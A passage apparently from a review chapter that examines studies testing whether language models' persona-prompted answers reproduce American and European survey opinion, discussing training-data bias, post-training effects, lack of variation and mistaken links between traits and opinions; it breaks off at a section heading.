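*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with both their training text and a survey. The survey asked Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 answers on each. For example, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. The researchers asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times each. They then searched five open training sets for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document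 supported the Court's decision.

OLMo provides the best test because Xu and colleagues had its exact training set, Dolma. It is an earlier version of the open model that Ceron and colleagues studied. Across the 32 cases, OLMo's answers correlated with the Dolma documents at 0.57 for one post-trained version and 0.63 for another. Both versions matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. This supports the idea that a model's opinions can follow its training text even where the text differs from public opinion.

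But GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched Dolma and two other open sets better than it matched any of those groups. A match with one set therefore does not identify the text that produced an answer. Another problem is that Llama rated the documents. If language models share a political lean, its ratings may share it too, which could make the documents look more like the models' answers. Llama's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on a sample of 80 documents, which is low enough to allow this bias.

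The number of relevant documents can also be small. A search of Dolma for documents on the lethal injection case, using keywords such as "capital punishment", returned 206. A model's answer could come from these, or from thousands of others about crime, punishment and the courts that don't contain the keywords.

### Who writes the text

Nobody records the age, income or party of the people who write the web pages in a training set. A page's address may identify the publisher, but seldom the kind of person who wrote it. When Ceron and colleagues call a document left-leaning, they are describing its content, whether the writer was a student, a journalist or a charity's press office.

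Twitter is a partial exception, because researchers can estimate people's politics from the accounts they follow. Jiang and colleagues identified 2.5 times as many Democrats as Republicans, in line with a Pew estimate they used as a guide. But the Democrats wrote only 1.6 times as many usable tweets, about 41 per Democrat compared with 66 per Republican, so each party's share of users is a poor measure of its share of the text. The figures depend partly on the stricter rule for counting someone as a Democrat, and they cover only people who follow politicians.

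Some training text comes from governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million articles from state media. Such articles make up a large part of the web data in several languages with little material online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that government control of the media already affects training data and, through it, what models write. A model asked for public opinion in one of these languages may reflect what a government publishes, and correcting for the age or education of individual writers would not remove that error.

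### From one-sided text to a real mixture

The experiments with further training show that text can change a model's opinions. It is harder to attribute a particular survey error to the mix of views in a real training set, because the size of the effect is unknown. The same mix could produce a small error, a huge one or none. In the main pre-training set of Olmo 3, the newer open model, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, so 64% of the political documents leaned left. Suppose the documents about free buses are also 64% in favour. A model that reproduced this share would predict 64% support, while a model that always gave the most common answer would predict 100%. A model that had also learned from published polls might predict the correct figure.

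Jiang and colleagues trained their models on entirely one-sided text for ten passes, and Chu and colleagues trained theirs on news for 20. Ordinary pre-training mixes opposing documents together and usually uses each one only a few times. Extrapolating from these experiments to ordinary pre-training assumes that a 64% share has a proportionate effect, which none of these experiments tested.

Post-training makes the cause harder to trace. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that training on example responses quickly brought their positions into line with those examples, while later training on preferences changed little. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models and concluded that bias about countries and world politics originates in post-training. But in the study by Ceron and colleagues,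 Olmo 3 already had its lean on policy issues before post-training. Both findings could be right, because a model may acquire its views on welfare and on foreign governments at different stages. Ceron and colleagues did not test Olmo 3 at intervals during pre-training, so their results cannot show when its lean appeared or which documents it was trained on just before that.

A direct test would train several models from scratch with the same settings and amount of text, varying only the proportions from different kinds of writers. If the survey error shrank steadily as the mix of writers came closer to that of the public, the mix would be the cause. Xu and colleagues point out that pre-training experiments are expensive, which is why most researchers have settled for further training or correlations. Jiang and colleagues' models trained only on tweets show that the test is affordable with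 a very small model, but such a model can do little more than repeat its training text.

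## Single issues: climate change, the war in Ukraine and the limits of demographic prompts

A vote depends on party more than almost any other survey answer does, so GPT-3's success with ANES voters left open whether a model could predict opinions on particular policies. Three early studies tested this by giving persona prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT models, all of which had gone through post-training.

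### Seven policy questions

In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) asked GPT-3.5 seven questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. To make the test harder, they looked for questions on which age or gender mattered a lot and ideology relatively little. Their prompts described 80 kinds of person, combining five ideologies, four age ranges, two genders and two racial categories (white and non-white). They collected 100 responses per question for each kind of person, or 56,000 in total, for about $18.

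The prompt was to write a letter to a newspaper "expressing a clear point of view" and to put a numerical score for the writer's position at the top. People who write such letters usually hold firm opinions, so the format may have made the answers more extreme.

For six of the questions, the researchers compared the average answers of the five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative, with the survey's averages:

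| Question | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Banning all abortions | 0.98 | 6% |
| Approval of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | about 10% or less |
| Feeling safe around the police | 0.93 | 38% |
| Background checks for gun buyers under 21 | 0.91 | 29% |
| Increasing fossil fuel production | 0.86 | 23% |
| Importing prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31% |

The correlations are high, but each is calculated from five points, and a correlation doesn't measure errors in the overall level. The error column shows the difference between the predicted and real scores as a percentage of the real score. If 80% of a group supports a policy, on a scale where 1 means "support" and 2 means "oppose", the group's average is 1.2. A prediction 29% too high would be about 1.55, which means 45% support. A model can therefore rank the ideological groups correctly and still predict that only a minority of a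 group supports a policy when a large majority does.

On guns and drug imports, the model predicted a sudden jump between liberals and conservatives, but real opinion changed gradually from one group to the next. It also exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel around the police.

The model predicted differences by age, race and gender less accurately. In the survey, older people felt much safer around the police than younger people, and younger people were less supportive of producing more fossil fuel. The model predicted neither pattern. It also did not predict women's greater opposition to drug imports, though it correctly predicted a small racial difference in feelings about the police.

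On abortion, the model made the opposite mistake. It predicted a gap between men and women about half as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives, but the real gender gap was far smaller. People often write about abortion as a women's issue, so someone who had read the arguments but not the polls might expect a large gender gap.

### A war that began after the training text ended

The seventh question was about the war in Ukraine. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion, and the survey took place in autumn 2022. Sanders and colleagues added the year of the invasion to the question, so the prompt at least included the basic fact that Russia had invaded.

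Survey respondents of every ideology largely supported American involvement in the war in Ukraine. The model predicted much less support overall and expected very liberal people to oppose it. In one sample letter, a young liberal man objected to the deaths and the expense and argued that the United States should not police the world. Sanders and colleagues point out that this resembles left-wing opposition to the invasion of Iraq. The model had applied an older pattern of liberal opposition to military intervention to a war in which a Democratic president strongly supported the country under attack.

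The comparison probably overstates the model's error somewhat. The survey let people tick a statement that the United States should not get involved. The researchers treated a tick as "strongly agree" and an empty box as "strongly disagree", but someone who leaves a box empty may have no firm opinion. This coding could make public support for involvement look more uniform than it was, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted opposition specifically among very liberal people.

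An old training set does not always cause such errors. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, also after the model's training text ended, yet the model's most accurate predictions were about abortion and the Court. Liberals and conservatives still disagreed on those subjects as they had before. A model can predict opinion about new events if people divide along familiar lines, but it cannot identify the events on which they will divide differently.

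This kind of error is weak evidence of whose opinions the training text contains. Even if OpenAI had collected writing from a perfect cross-section of Americans up to September 2021, that writing would have contained nothing about their reaction to the invasion in February 2022. GPT-3 Curie's error about Anthony Fauci had the same cause.

### A new candidate and an old one

Sanders and colleagues suggested that web access could help by giving a model recent information. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, tested this on the 2024 presidential election. They used a public collection of answers that Cen and other researchers had gathered from language models almost daily during the campaign. Each model had to predict, with no persona in the prompt, what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, and what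 percentage would say the same of Donald Trump.

Parikh and colleagues compared the answers with five national polls from July to October. All nine model versions in the Harris comparison overestimated how many people liked her. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well over 80%. For Trump, the predictions were usually off by 5 to 10 points, too low compared with two of the polls and too high compared with the other three.

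Web access did not reliably reduce the errors. Models with access changed their answers more often but still overestimated Harris's popularity. Many models gave the same figure for days at a time, and GPT-4o's figure for Trump never changed.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of varied writing about Trump to learn from, but much less about Harris, who became the candidate only that summer. This could explain why the models' estimates varied more for Harris, but not why they were all too high, since a shortage of information should make some estimates too low. GPT-3.5 Turbo also fits the explanation poorly, because its training text had one of the earliest cut-off dates, yet it was one of the two most accurate models on Harris.

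Favourable coverage in the training text could explain the direction, as could post-training that discourages negative statements about a candidate. Parikh and colleagues list both skewed text and safety training as possible causes. Some models refused to predict the figures, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump, so developers' rules about elections affected some of the output. The models that answered may also have been the most overconfident.

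The result is an exception to the finding that models do better when they estimate percentages than when they play a person. These prompts asked for percentages, and several models were still wrong by 20 points or more.

### Does knowing someone's age and race reveal their view of global warming?

*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on national surveys from 2017 and 2021. When the prompt included demographic traits, the models reproduced people's presidential votes well but not their opinions on global warming.

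Given only demographics, the models predicted that almost everyone in the United States believes global warming is happening. The real figure was about 73%, according to George Mason University's 2024 summary of the study *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* The models may have given the correct answer to a factual question instead of predicting a person's answer. Most careful writing about global warming states that the planet is warming, and post-training rewards accurate statements. A prompt about a person's age and ethnicity gives the model little reason to answer "no".

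The researchers then added three traits: how important the person considered global warming, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew that scientists agree about it. With these in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 53% to 91%, depending on the question.

The added traits behind that improvement are themselves opinions about global warming or close to them. Someone who considers the problem very important almost certainly believes it exists. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-4 can infer one climate opinion from another, but not that it can identify which Americans hold them. A pollster who already had these answers would also have less need for the prediction.

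The accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline. Splinter's *Why Ask People What They Think About Climate Change*, a hostile news report on the study, gives a top accuracy of 85% on whether global warming is happening, which fell to 75% when "don't know" was also an option. About 73% of people in the survey said "yes", so always predicting "yes" would have been nearly as accurate as the model was with all three options.

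Even the best combination, GPT-4 with the extra traits, underestimated how many Black Americans believe in global warming. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* (2023), reports the same error for how worried they are about it. Lee and colleagues attributed this to training data that underrepresents some groups, but they could not check because they had no access to OpenAI's training text.

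Later evidence makes that explanation harder to accept. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5, the traits of 978 people from the December 2024 round of the same survey series. This time the models overestimated Black respondents' concern, by about three points on a 100-point scale relative to white respondents. A shortage of writing by Black Americans could make predictions about them inaccurate, but it does not by itself explain the direction of the error. The two studies differed in the models, the year and the traits in the prompt, and any of these differences could have reversed the error.

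Kim and colleagues also looked at combinations of traits, such as race and gender. In the survey, white and Hispanic women were more concerned about climate change than men in the same group, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted that women would be more concerned than men in all three groups. They seem to have applied a common generalisation about women to Black women, for whom it did not hold.

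The largest error was for very conservative Black men, whose concern the models underestimated by 19 points. This figure is unreliable because the sample had only 105 Black respondents. If they were as likely as the other respondents to be very conservative, only about ten of them were, men and women combined.

The answers also varied 28% less than the real ones, and the models generally overestimated concern in unconcerned groups and underestimated it in concerned ones. These personas included party and ideology, but this was not enough to reproduce the range of American opinion. The errors also differed between models. Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern by 7.5 points relative to moderates, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 2.7.

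### Personas drawn from population totals

Ordinary silicon sampling needs a real person's traits for every persona, which a pollster may not have. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used only totals from the 2020 ANES, such as the share of respondents who were women or strong Democrats. They drew each persona's eight traits, including party, ideology, race and church attendance, at random from those shares, creating 5,441 personas for GPT-3.5.

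Because the program drew each trait separately, it could create an extremely liberal strong Republican. Even so, Joe Biden's average predicted share over ten runs was 57.4%, very close to the 58.9% among the real respondents. A silicon sample that copied real people's combinations of traits gave him 55.6%.

Sun and colleagues measured the match with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If *p* is the survey's share for an answer and *q* is the model's, the divergence is the sum over all answers of

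*p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The average for the vote was 0.0004. For comparison, predicting a 50/50 split would have given about 0.016.

The result for the whole sample hid large errors in how each party's supporters were predicted to vote. The model gave Biden 99.96% of Democrats' votes and Trump 99.22% of Republicans', both more extreme than the real votes. Independents were the hardest group to predict. If nearly every partisan persona votes for its own party, the total depends mostly on how many Democrats and Republicans are in the sample, and Sun and colleagues had copied those numbers from the survey. This would explain why scrambling the other traits reduced accuracy so little. The researchers also acknowledge that the model's training data may have included ANES results.

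They then tried ten policy questions, and the predictions matched the survey on only one, whether the government should reduce income inequality. That match came largely from errors about different groups cancelling out, since the KL divergence was about 0.30 for Democrats and 0.34 for independents. The prediction was "better" for 90% of the personas on whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the country better. It was that it makes no difference for 96% on whether a family is better off if the man works and the woman stays at home.

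Averaged over the ten questions, the model was least accurate for Black respondents (0.63), independents (0.58) and Democrats (0.55), and most accurate for white respondents (0.25). Two of the questions show what went wrong:

| Group | Same-sex marriage: survey | Same-sex marriage: GPT-3.5 | Admitting refugees: survey | Admitting refugees: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86% | 100% | 74% | 98% |
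| Independents | 71% | 93% | 44% | 35% |
| Republicans | 51% | 40% | 35% | 59% |
| White | 70% | 77% | 55% | 73% |
| Black | 57% | 96% | 49% | 88% |

*Percentage in favour.*

Sun and colleagues attribute the error to a bias towards "harmlessness". In post-training, OpenAI taught its models to avoid discriminatory or hurtful statements, and the researchers think this also affected the models' answers to questions where many real people give answers that might offend. They add that the effect seems stronger for some groups, such as Black respondents.

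The refugee answers fit a harmlessness bias well, since even the Republican personas were far more welcoming than real Republicans. The answers on same-sex marriage do not fit, because the Republican personas were less supportive than real Republicans, and a harmlessness bias would have pushed them toward more support. The model exaggerated the gap between the parties on this issue from 35 points to 60.

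Party may also explain much of the error about Black respondents. The model predicted that they would be 18 points more supportive of same-sex marriage than white respondents, when they were actually 13 points less supportive. Most Black Americans are Democrats, so most of the Black personas were too, and the model predicted that nearly every Democrat would support same-sex marriage.

When asked about the economy, 93% of the independent personas answered "neither good nor bad", compared with 39% of real independents. The model seems to have treated "independent" as if it meant neutral, but a person who belongs to neither party can still think the economy is terrible.

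### Differences that people write about

In these tests, the models used ideology and party more readily than other traits. We would expect this if a model learns group differences from people's descriptions of them. News stories often report what Democrats and Republicans think, and partisans state their party when they argue. Far fewer people write about how the old and the young differ over fossil fuel production, or how men and women differ over imported medicines. Where a difference is well known, as with gender and abortion, the model may predict a gap of the size people would expect from the public debate.

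None of the researchers counted how often training text links an opinion to a party or an age group, so this remains a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that real partisan differences are larger and therefore easier to predict. The police question is some evidence against that, because the model missed the age difference even though it was among the strongest demographic patterns in the survey.

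In their follow-up to the first ChatGPT study, Gong and colleagues found that race and gender made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. This is consistent with the weak results for demographics, because a model that predicts the same figure for men and women can be nearly right about each group and still fail to predict the difference between them.

Gong and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with the subject in a partly predictable way. A statistical model using only the question's wording, the group and the form of the prompt explained about half of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's errors on new questions. GPT-4o-mini's predictions tended to be better on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender, all of which Americans debate at length.

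How much one trait affects a model's prediction also depends on the other traits in the prompt. When Kim and colleagues gave their models only a person's gender, the models overestimated women's concern about the climate, relative to men's, by 13.5 points. With the full description, they underestimated it by 2.1 points. The models and their training text were the same in both cases, so the direction of an error about women can depend on what else the prompt mentions.

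## ChatGPT's feelings toward social groups, compared with 7,530 ANES respondents

Public opinion researchers usually want to know more than percentages, such as whether older people feel differently about a party from younger people with the same income, or how many people a new survey needs to interview. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested whether a silicon sample could be used to answer such questions. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and "feeling thermometer" questions, which ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral.

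### Thirty answers for every respondent

The researchers copied their personas from 7,530 people who answered the ANES in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included the year and the person's age, race or ethnicity, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. In each reply, the model rated 16 groups, including the two parties, Muslims, Christians and women. The researchers ran each persona 30 times, which produced about 3.6 million ratings. The ANES included only 11 of the groups, so the comparison covers those.

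The conditions favoured the model, since its training text includes a great deal about American politics and extends past the dates of both surveys. But post-training made it harder to get answers. According to the paper's online supplement, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), the model often refused early versions of the prompt. Refusals became rare after the researchers told it to answer from the person's perspective, using only the political knowledge that person would have.

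### Similar averages, exaggerated partisans

For all 11 groups, ChatGPT's average rating was within one standard deviation of the survey average, and the order from coldest to warmest was largely the same. Being within one standard deviation is a loose standard, since for many of these ratings it allows an error of up to about 20 points.

The results for each party's supporters were worse. The simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did. The simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. These errors were typically 10 to 20 points and resemble the exaggeration that Pew found. They were much less visible in the averages for the whole sample.

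Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, looked more closely at rare groups such as Black Republicans. They gave a range of models the traits of people in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and asked for each person's position on 30 policy questions. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Group | Respondents | Median error | Questions with the correct majority |
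|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 9 points | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 11 points | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 11 points | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29 points | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 50% |

For Black Republicans, the model predicted the majority's position correctly on only half the questions, no better than chance. But its typical error was no larger than for white Republicans. If Black Republicans are more evenly divided on these policies, an error of the same size would more often make the model predict the wrong majority. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its own majorities may also be wrong on some close questions.

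The larger problem in these data is the error for Republicans of any race, nearly three times the error for Democrats. Every model that Shor and colleagues tested had a larger median error for Republicans. GPT-5 mini, a much newer model, was off by 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats. A shortage of Republican writing in the training text could cause this, and so could post-training.

### Too little variation

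On average, the model's ratings varied only about 40% as much as the survey's, even though the researchers used a temperature of 1 and compared a single draw per person instead of averaging all 30 draws.

Bisbee and colleagues showed the practical cost with a calculation that researchers often make before a survey. In the 2012 ANES, partisans rated their own party 47.4 points more warmly than the other party, on average. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether this gap has grown. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* points, when the gap has a standard deviation of *s* from person to person, the researcher needs roughly this many people:

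*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Between 2016 and 2020, the gap grew by 7.8 points in the human data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the formula gives a required sample of 127 people. In the model's data, the gap grew by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1, which gives 13. The published figures are 129 and 16, probably because they account for the uncertainty in small samples. A researcher who trusted the model and recruited 16 real people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

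The model's lack of variation lowers the formula's result more than its exaggerated change does. The formula gives 33 people with the survey's change and the model's standard deviation, and about 50 with the model's change and the survey's standard deviation.

Exaggerated differences between the parties can also hide a lack of variation within them. Suppose the two parties are equal in size, and Democrats rate the Democratic Party at 70 on average while Republicans rate it at 30, with a standard deviation of 22 within each party. A model puts the averages at 80 and 20, with a standard deviation of only 8. The overall standard deviation is about 30 for the people (the square root of 22² + 20²) and about 31 for the model (the square root of 8² + 30²). The overall spread looks right, even though the model exaggerates the gap between the parties and understates the variation within them. This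 may be why the lack of variation in GPT-3.5's ratings was most obvious for racial and religious groups, about which the parties generally disagree less than about each other. GPT-4's ratings of the two parties varied even more than people's did.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured the two errors separately. They built personas from 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, using 31 traits, mostly personal values such as the importance of following traditions. The traits did not include party or ideology. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

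The 31 traits accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. The variation between personas was 47% as large as the total variation among people in GPT-5-mini's answers, and 62% as large in Gemini's. If the models had always given the correct average answer for each persona, the figure would have been about 19%. The models therefore exaggerated the differences between kinds of people. They also left out most of the disagreement among people of the same kind.

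When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the same persona and question three times, its answers varied only 12% as much as those of people with the same traits. Its answers correlated at just 0.26 with those of the particular people it was imitating, but at 0.55 with the estimated average for people of that kind. The people's own answers correlated with that average at 0.44. A silicon sample can therefore be a fair guide to what is typical of a group even if it predicts individual members poorly.

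### Wrong links between traits and opinions

A regression estimates how much a rating changes with one trait among people who are alike in the others. Bisbee and colleagues ran one on the human data and one on the silicon data for each of the 11 groups in each survey year. Between the two, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the silicon data would therefore have got the direction of a relationship wrong in about 15% of all cases. Some of these traits may have had almost no effect among real people, so the change of sign would matter little for them.

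The coefficients for ideology matched best. Those for party mostly had the right sign but tended to be too large, and those for the other traits matched much less closely.

The results for age show that a model can reproduce a simple comparison while getting the underlying relationship wrong. Older respondents were cooler toward the Democratic Party than younger ones, and so were the older personas. But older Americans also differ from younger ones in income, marital status and ideology. Among respondents who were alike in these and the other traits, the age difference disappeared in 2016 and, if anything, reversed in 2020, but it remained among the personas.

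The lack of variation also makes weak relationships look certain. In the model's answers, being registered to vote was significantly related to ratings of nine of the 11 groups, but in the 2020 survey it was detectably related to ratings of only one, and only marginally.

### The right percentages from the wrong people

Links between opinions are even harder to check. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 40 want only stricter gun laws, 40 want only lower taxes, 10 want both and 10 want neither. A silicon sample with 25 people of each kind would have the right percentage on each question, 50%, but far too many people who want both or neither.

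Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this problem using 100 questions from the 2024 ANES and 100 from the American part of the World Values Survey. For each real person, they found the artificial respondent with the most similar answers. They took the distance within which 95% of these pairs fell and divided it by the same figure for real people matched with other real people. A score of 1 means that the artificial respondents resemble people as closely as a second sample of people would, and higher scores mean a worse match.

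| Source of the respondents | ANES | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that includes links between pairs of questions | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human percentages | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Six language models | 1.28–1.37 | 1.20–1.28 |
| The same six, after correcting their percentages | 1.18–1.23 | 1.13–1.15 |

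All six language models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately, ignoring links between answers. The comparison favors the statistical methods, because they used the answers of the same people they were tested on. When the researchers corrected the language models' percentages on each question, the models did better than the separate draws, so their answers reflected something about which opinions go together. They still did worse than the statistical model that includes links between pairs of questions.

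Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models produced artificial respondents who were too typical, close to some real respondents but far from the unusual ones. On the ANES questions, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models also produced combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the survey. More capable models did a little better, and in a smaller test on the ANES, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the separate draws. Generating more respondents also helped, but three models still scored above 1 with 10,000 artificial respondents for every 100 real ones.

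Suchecki and Florès found that the models' answers were similarly narrow in their European data. People's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while each model's varied along about five.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares averages for ten groups, including men, women, liberals and conservatives, instead of individual people. Among real people, the average answers to some pairs of questions rise and fall together across groups. The small model Phi-3-mini barely reproduced this pattern with persona prompts. Its correlations between questions correlated at only 0.16 with the human ones, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample. A version trained on posts from Reddit forums for each group came closer to the human percentages on single questions, but its correlations matched the human ones even less well, at 0.09.

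Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling each question's answers among the people in each group would not change this score, because every group average would stay the same. A high score would therefore be little evidence that a model predicts individual respondents' answers accurately. Phi-3-mini's low score means that it failed at the easier task of getting the differences between groups right.

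### What the description contains and how it is arranged

To find out which traits mattered, Bisbee and colleagues tested one prompt with only the demographic traits and another with only party, ideology, registration and political interest. The political prompt was about as accurate as the full one. Without the political traits, the errors grew sharply for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, gay people and Muslims. With the full prompt, the model's rating rose by about 0.63 points for each extra point in the real person's rating. With demographic traits alone, it rose by 0.09, so the model gave almost the same rating whether the real person had given 0 or 100.

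Real people's feelings about these groups also depend heavily on party, but the regressions show that the model relied on party too much. The European study suggests that models do this with whatever trait seems most closely related to the question, even when the persona doesn't include a party. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential traits for each question, the variation between GPT-5-mini's personas fell by about half. When they removed only the most influential trait, the next most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

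The order of the traits can also matter. Shor and colleagues described the same 200 people to GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times, keeping the wording the same but randomly reordering the traits each time. The gap between the highest and lowest support for a policy ranged from 6 points, for adding border patrols, to 20 points, for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape or incest. These gaps are between the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was between about 1 and 4 points. Results would also vary slightly if the same order were run repeatedly, so the order may not explain the whole range.

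### The same prompt in April and July

Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of their prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to April's. On 25 June, OpenAI replaced the default version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the July ratings were less extreme. On average, a rating of 0 in April became about 19 in July, and a rating of 100 became about 94. Within each party's personas, the April and July ratings were almost unrelated, so the two versions had little in common beyond the effect of party.

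OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed. The researchers suggest that further training on human ratings may have discouraged the coldest answers, or that OpenAI may have added new text. Their first draft presented exaggerated hostility between the parties as a main conclusion, but they moved it to the supplement because it appeared less consistently in later runs with the updated model and with other prompts. Using the model's errors to measure partisan bias in the pre-training text would therefore have given different results in April and three months later.

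### Other models and a change of pronoun

The researchers asked GPT-4 only about the parties, liberals and conservatives, and it did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its ratings rose by 0.58 points for each point in the real ratings, compared with 0.63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Progress has also been slow on policy questions. In tests by Shor and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 69.9% of people's answers correctly and GPT-5 mini predicted 70.5%.

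An open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, made the opposite error about partisans. It rated only the two parties, and its overall averages were within a fifth of a standard deviation of the survey's. But the partisans it simulated were generally cooler toward their own party and warmer toward the other than real partisans were. A researcher using it would have concluded that hostility between the parties had fallen since 2012, although it had risen. The regression results were about as bad as ChatGPT's, with 49% of coefficients significantly different from the survey's and 36% of those having the opposite sign.

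The milder ratings from Falcon's simulated partisans are weak evidence that its training text was less partisan. Falcon often failed to produce a rating, and the researchers averaged whatever valid ratings they got from ten attempts. The parties would also look alike if the model's ratings depended little on the persona.

Falcon's developers had published part of its training text, so the researchers could check whether the model might have memorised the survey. One of the web collections behind that text contained 482 pages from the ANES website, but none of the pages on the 2016 and 2020 surveys appeared to include thermometer results. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the accurate averages, although other websites could have reported the results.

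A reviewer suggested another reason for ChatGPT's exaggeration. Earlier research had found that Americans think their political opponents are more extreme than they really are, so a prompt that begins "You are" might lead a model to give an outsider's idea of a Republican. When Bisbee and colleagues changed the wording to "I am", the exaggeration shrank, and the personas were no longer too cold toward the opposing ideology. But the average error grew for every group except liberals and Muslims.

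The date of this run matters because OpenAI's update also made the ratings milder. The supplement dates the run to June in one place, before the update, and to 5 July in another, after it. But the update can't be the whole explanation, since the original prompt still exaggerated partisan differences in July.

### How much of this comes from pre-training?

Bisbee and colleagues did not test a base model, so their results cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training. One clue is that the personas' typical ratings of racial groups never fell below the neutral point of 50, whatever the personas' politics. Post-training that discourages hostile statements about race would produce this, and would also remove much of the variation in those ratings.

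Both pre-training and post-training may have contributed to the exaggeration of partisan feeling. If the wording "I am" does make partisans milder, the model may have learned different pictures of Republicans from their own writing and from other people's writing about them. That would be a bias from pre-training, though not necessarily one caused by a shortage of Republican writers. Post-training may then have amplified a stereotype already in the text, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found exaggerated group differences only in post-trained models.

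Post-training is also the more likely cause of the missing variation, given that text-davinci-003 concentrated so strongly on single answers. Suchecki and Florès consider post-training a plausible explanation for their own results but did not test it.

The error about age is the one most likely to come from pre-training. Journalists and people arguing about politics often mention that older Americans are more conservative, but they rarely compare older and younger people with the same income, marital status and ideology. A model trained on such text could easily apply the overall age difference even to people who are alike in those other ways. It could make this mistake even if Americans of every age and party had written the text in proportion to their numbers.

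## Questions the General Social Survey had not asked: prediction with and without survey data

A persona prompt usually gives a model a few facts about a person. Kim and Lee instead used people's answers to the rest of a survey, and tested whether a model could then fill the gaps in the General Social Survey (GSS). About 60% of GSS questions appear in only one year of the survey, and another 17% in only two.

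Kim and Lee released the first version of their paper in 2023 and have since revised it. They used answers from 68,846 Americans interviewed between 1972 and 2021. To simplify the task, they coded every answer as 1 if it was on the "yes" or "agree" side and 0 if it was anything else, including "neither".

### Skipped answers, missing years and unasked questions

An answer can be missing from a survey because one respondent skipped a question that others answered. It can also be missing because the survey didn't ask the question that year, or for decades. For example, the GSS has regularly asked whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry only since 2008. Other questions have never been in the survey. Kim and Lee imitated each case by hiding answers that the GSS did have. They hid scattered individual answers, then all of a question's answers from particular years, and finally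 all of its answers from every year.

The first version of the study called predicting answers to unasked questions "zero-shot" because the model had not been trained on anyone's answers to them. The current version calls it "unasked opinion prediction". Unlike a model that is only prompted, this one had been trained on answers to thousands of other questions, including answers from the same people whose opinions it was predicting, so the results reflect survey data as well as pre-training.

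The language model in this design only converts the text of each question into numbers. Kim and Lee used Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, which produces 4,096 numbers per question. They froze Alpaca's parameters, so the survey data could not change what it had already learned, and trained a single added layer to condense the 4,096 numbers to 50.

The model also represents each respondent and each survey year with 50 numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the known answers. Two people who answered alike on abortion and religion end up with similar numbers, so one person's view of same-sex marriage helps predict the other's. Another network combines the question, the person and the year into a probability that the answer is 1. Averaging these probabilities, using the survey's weights, gives a prediction for the whole public.

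### Ranking people correctly and getting the percentage wrong

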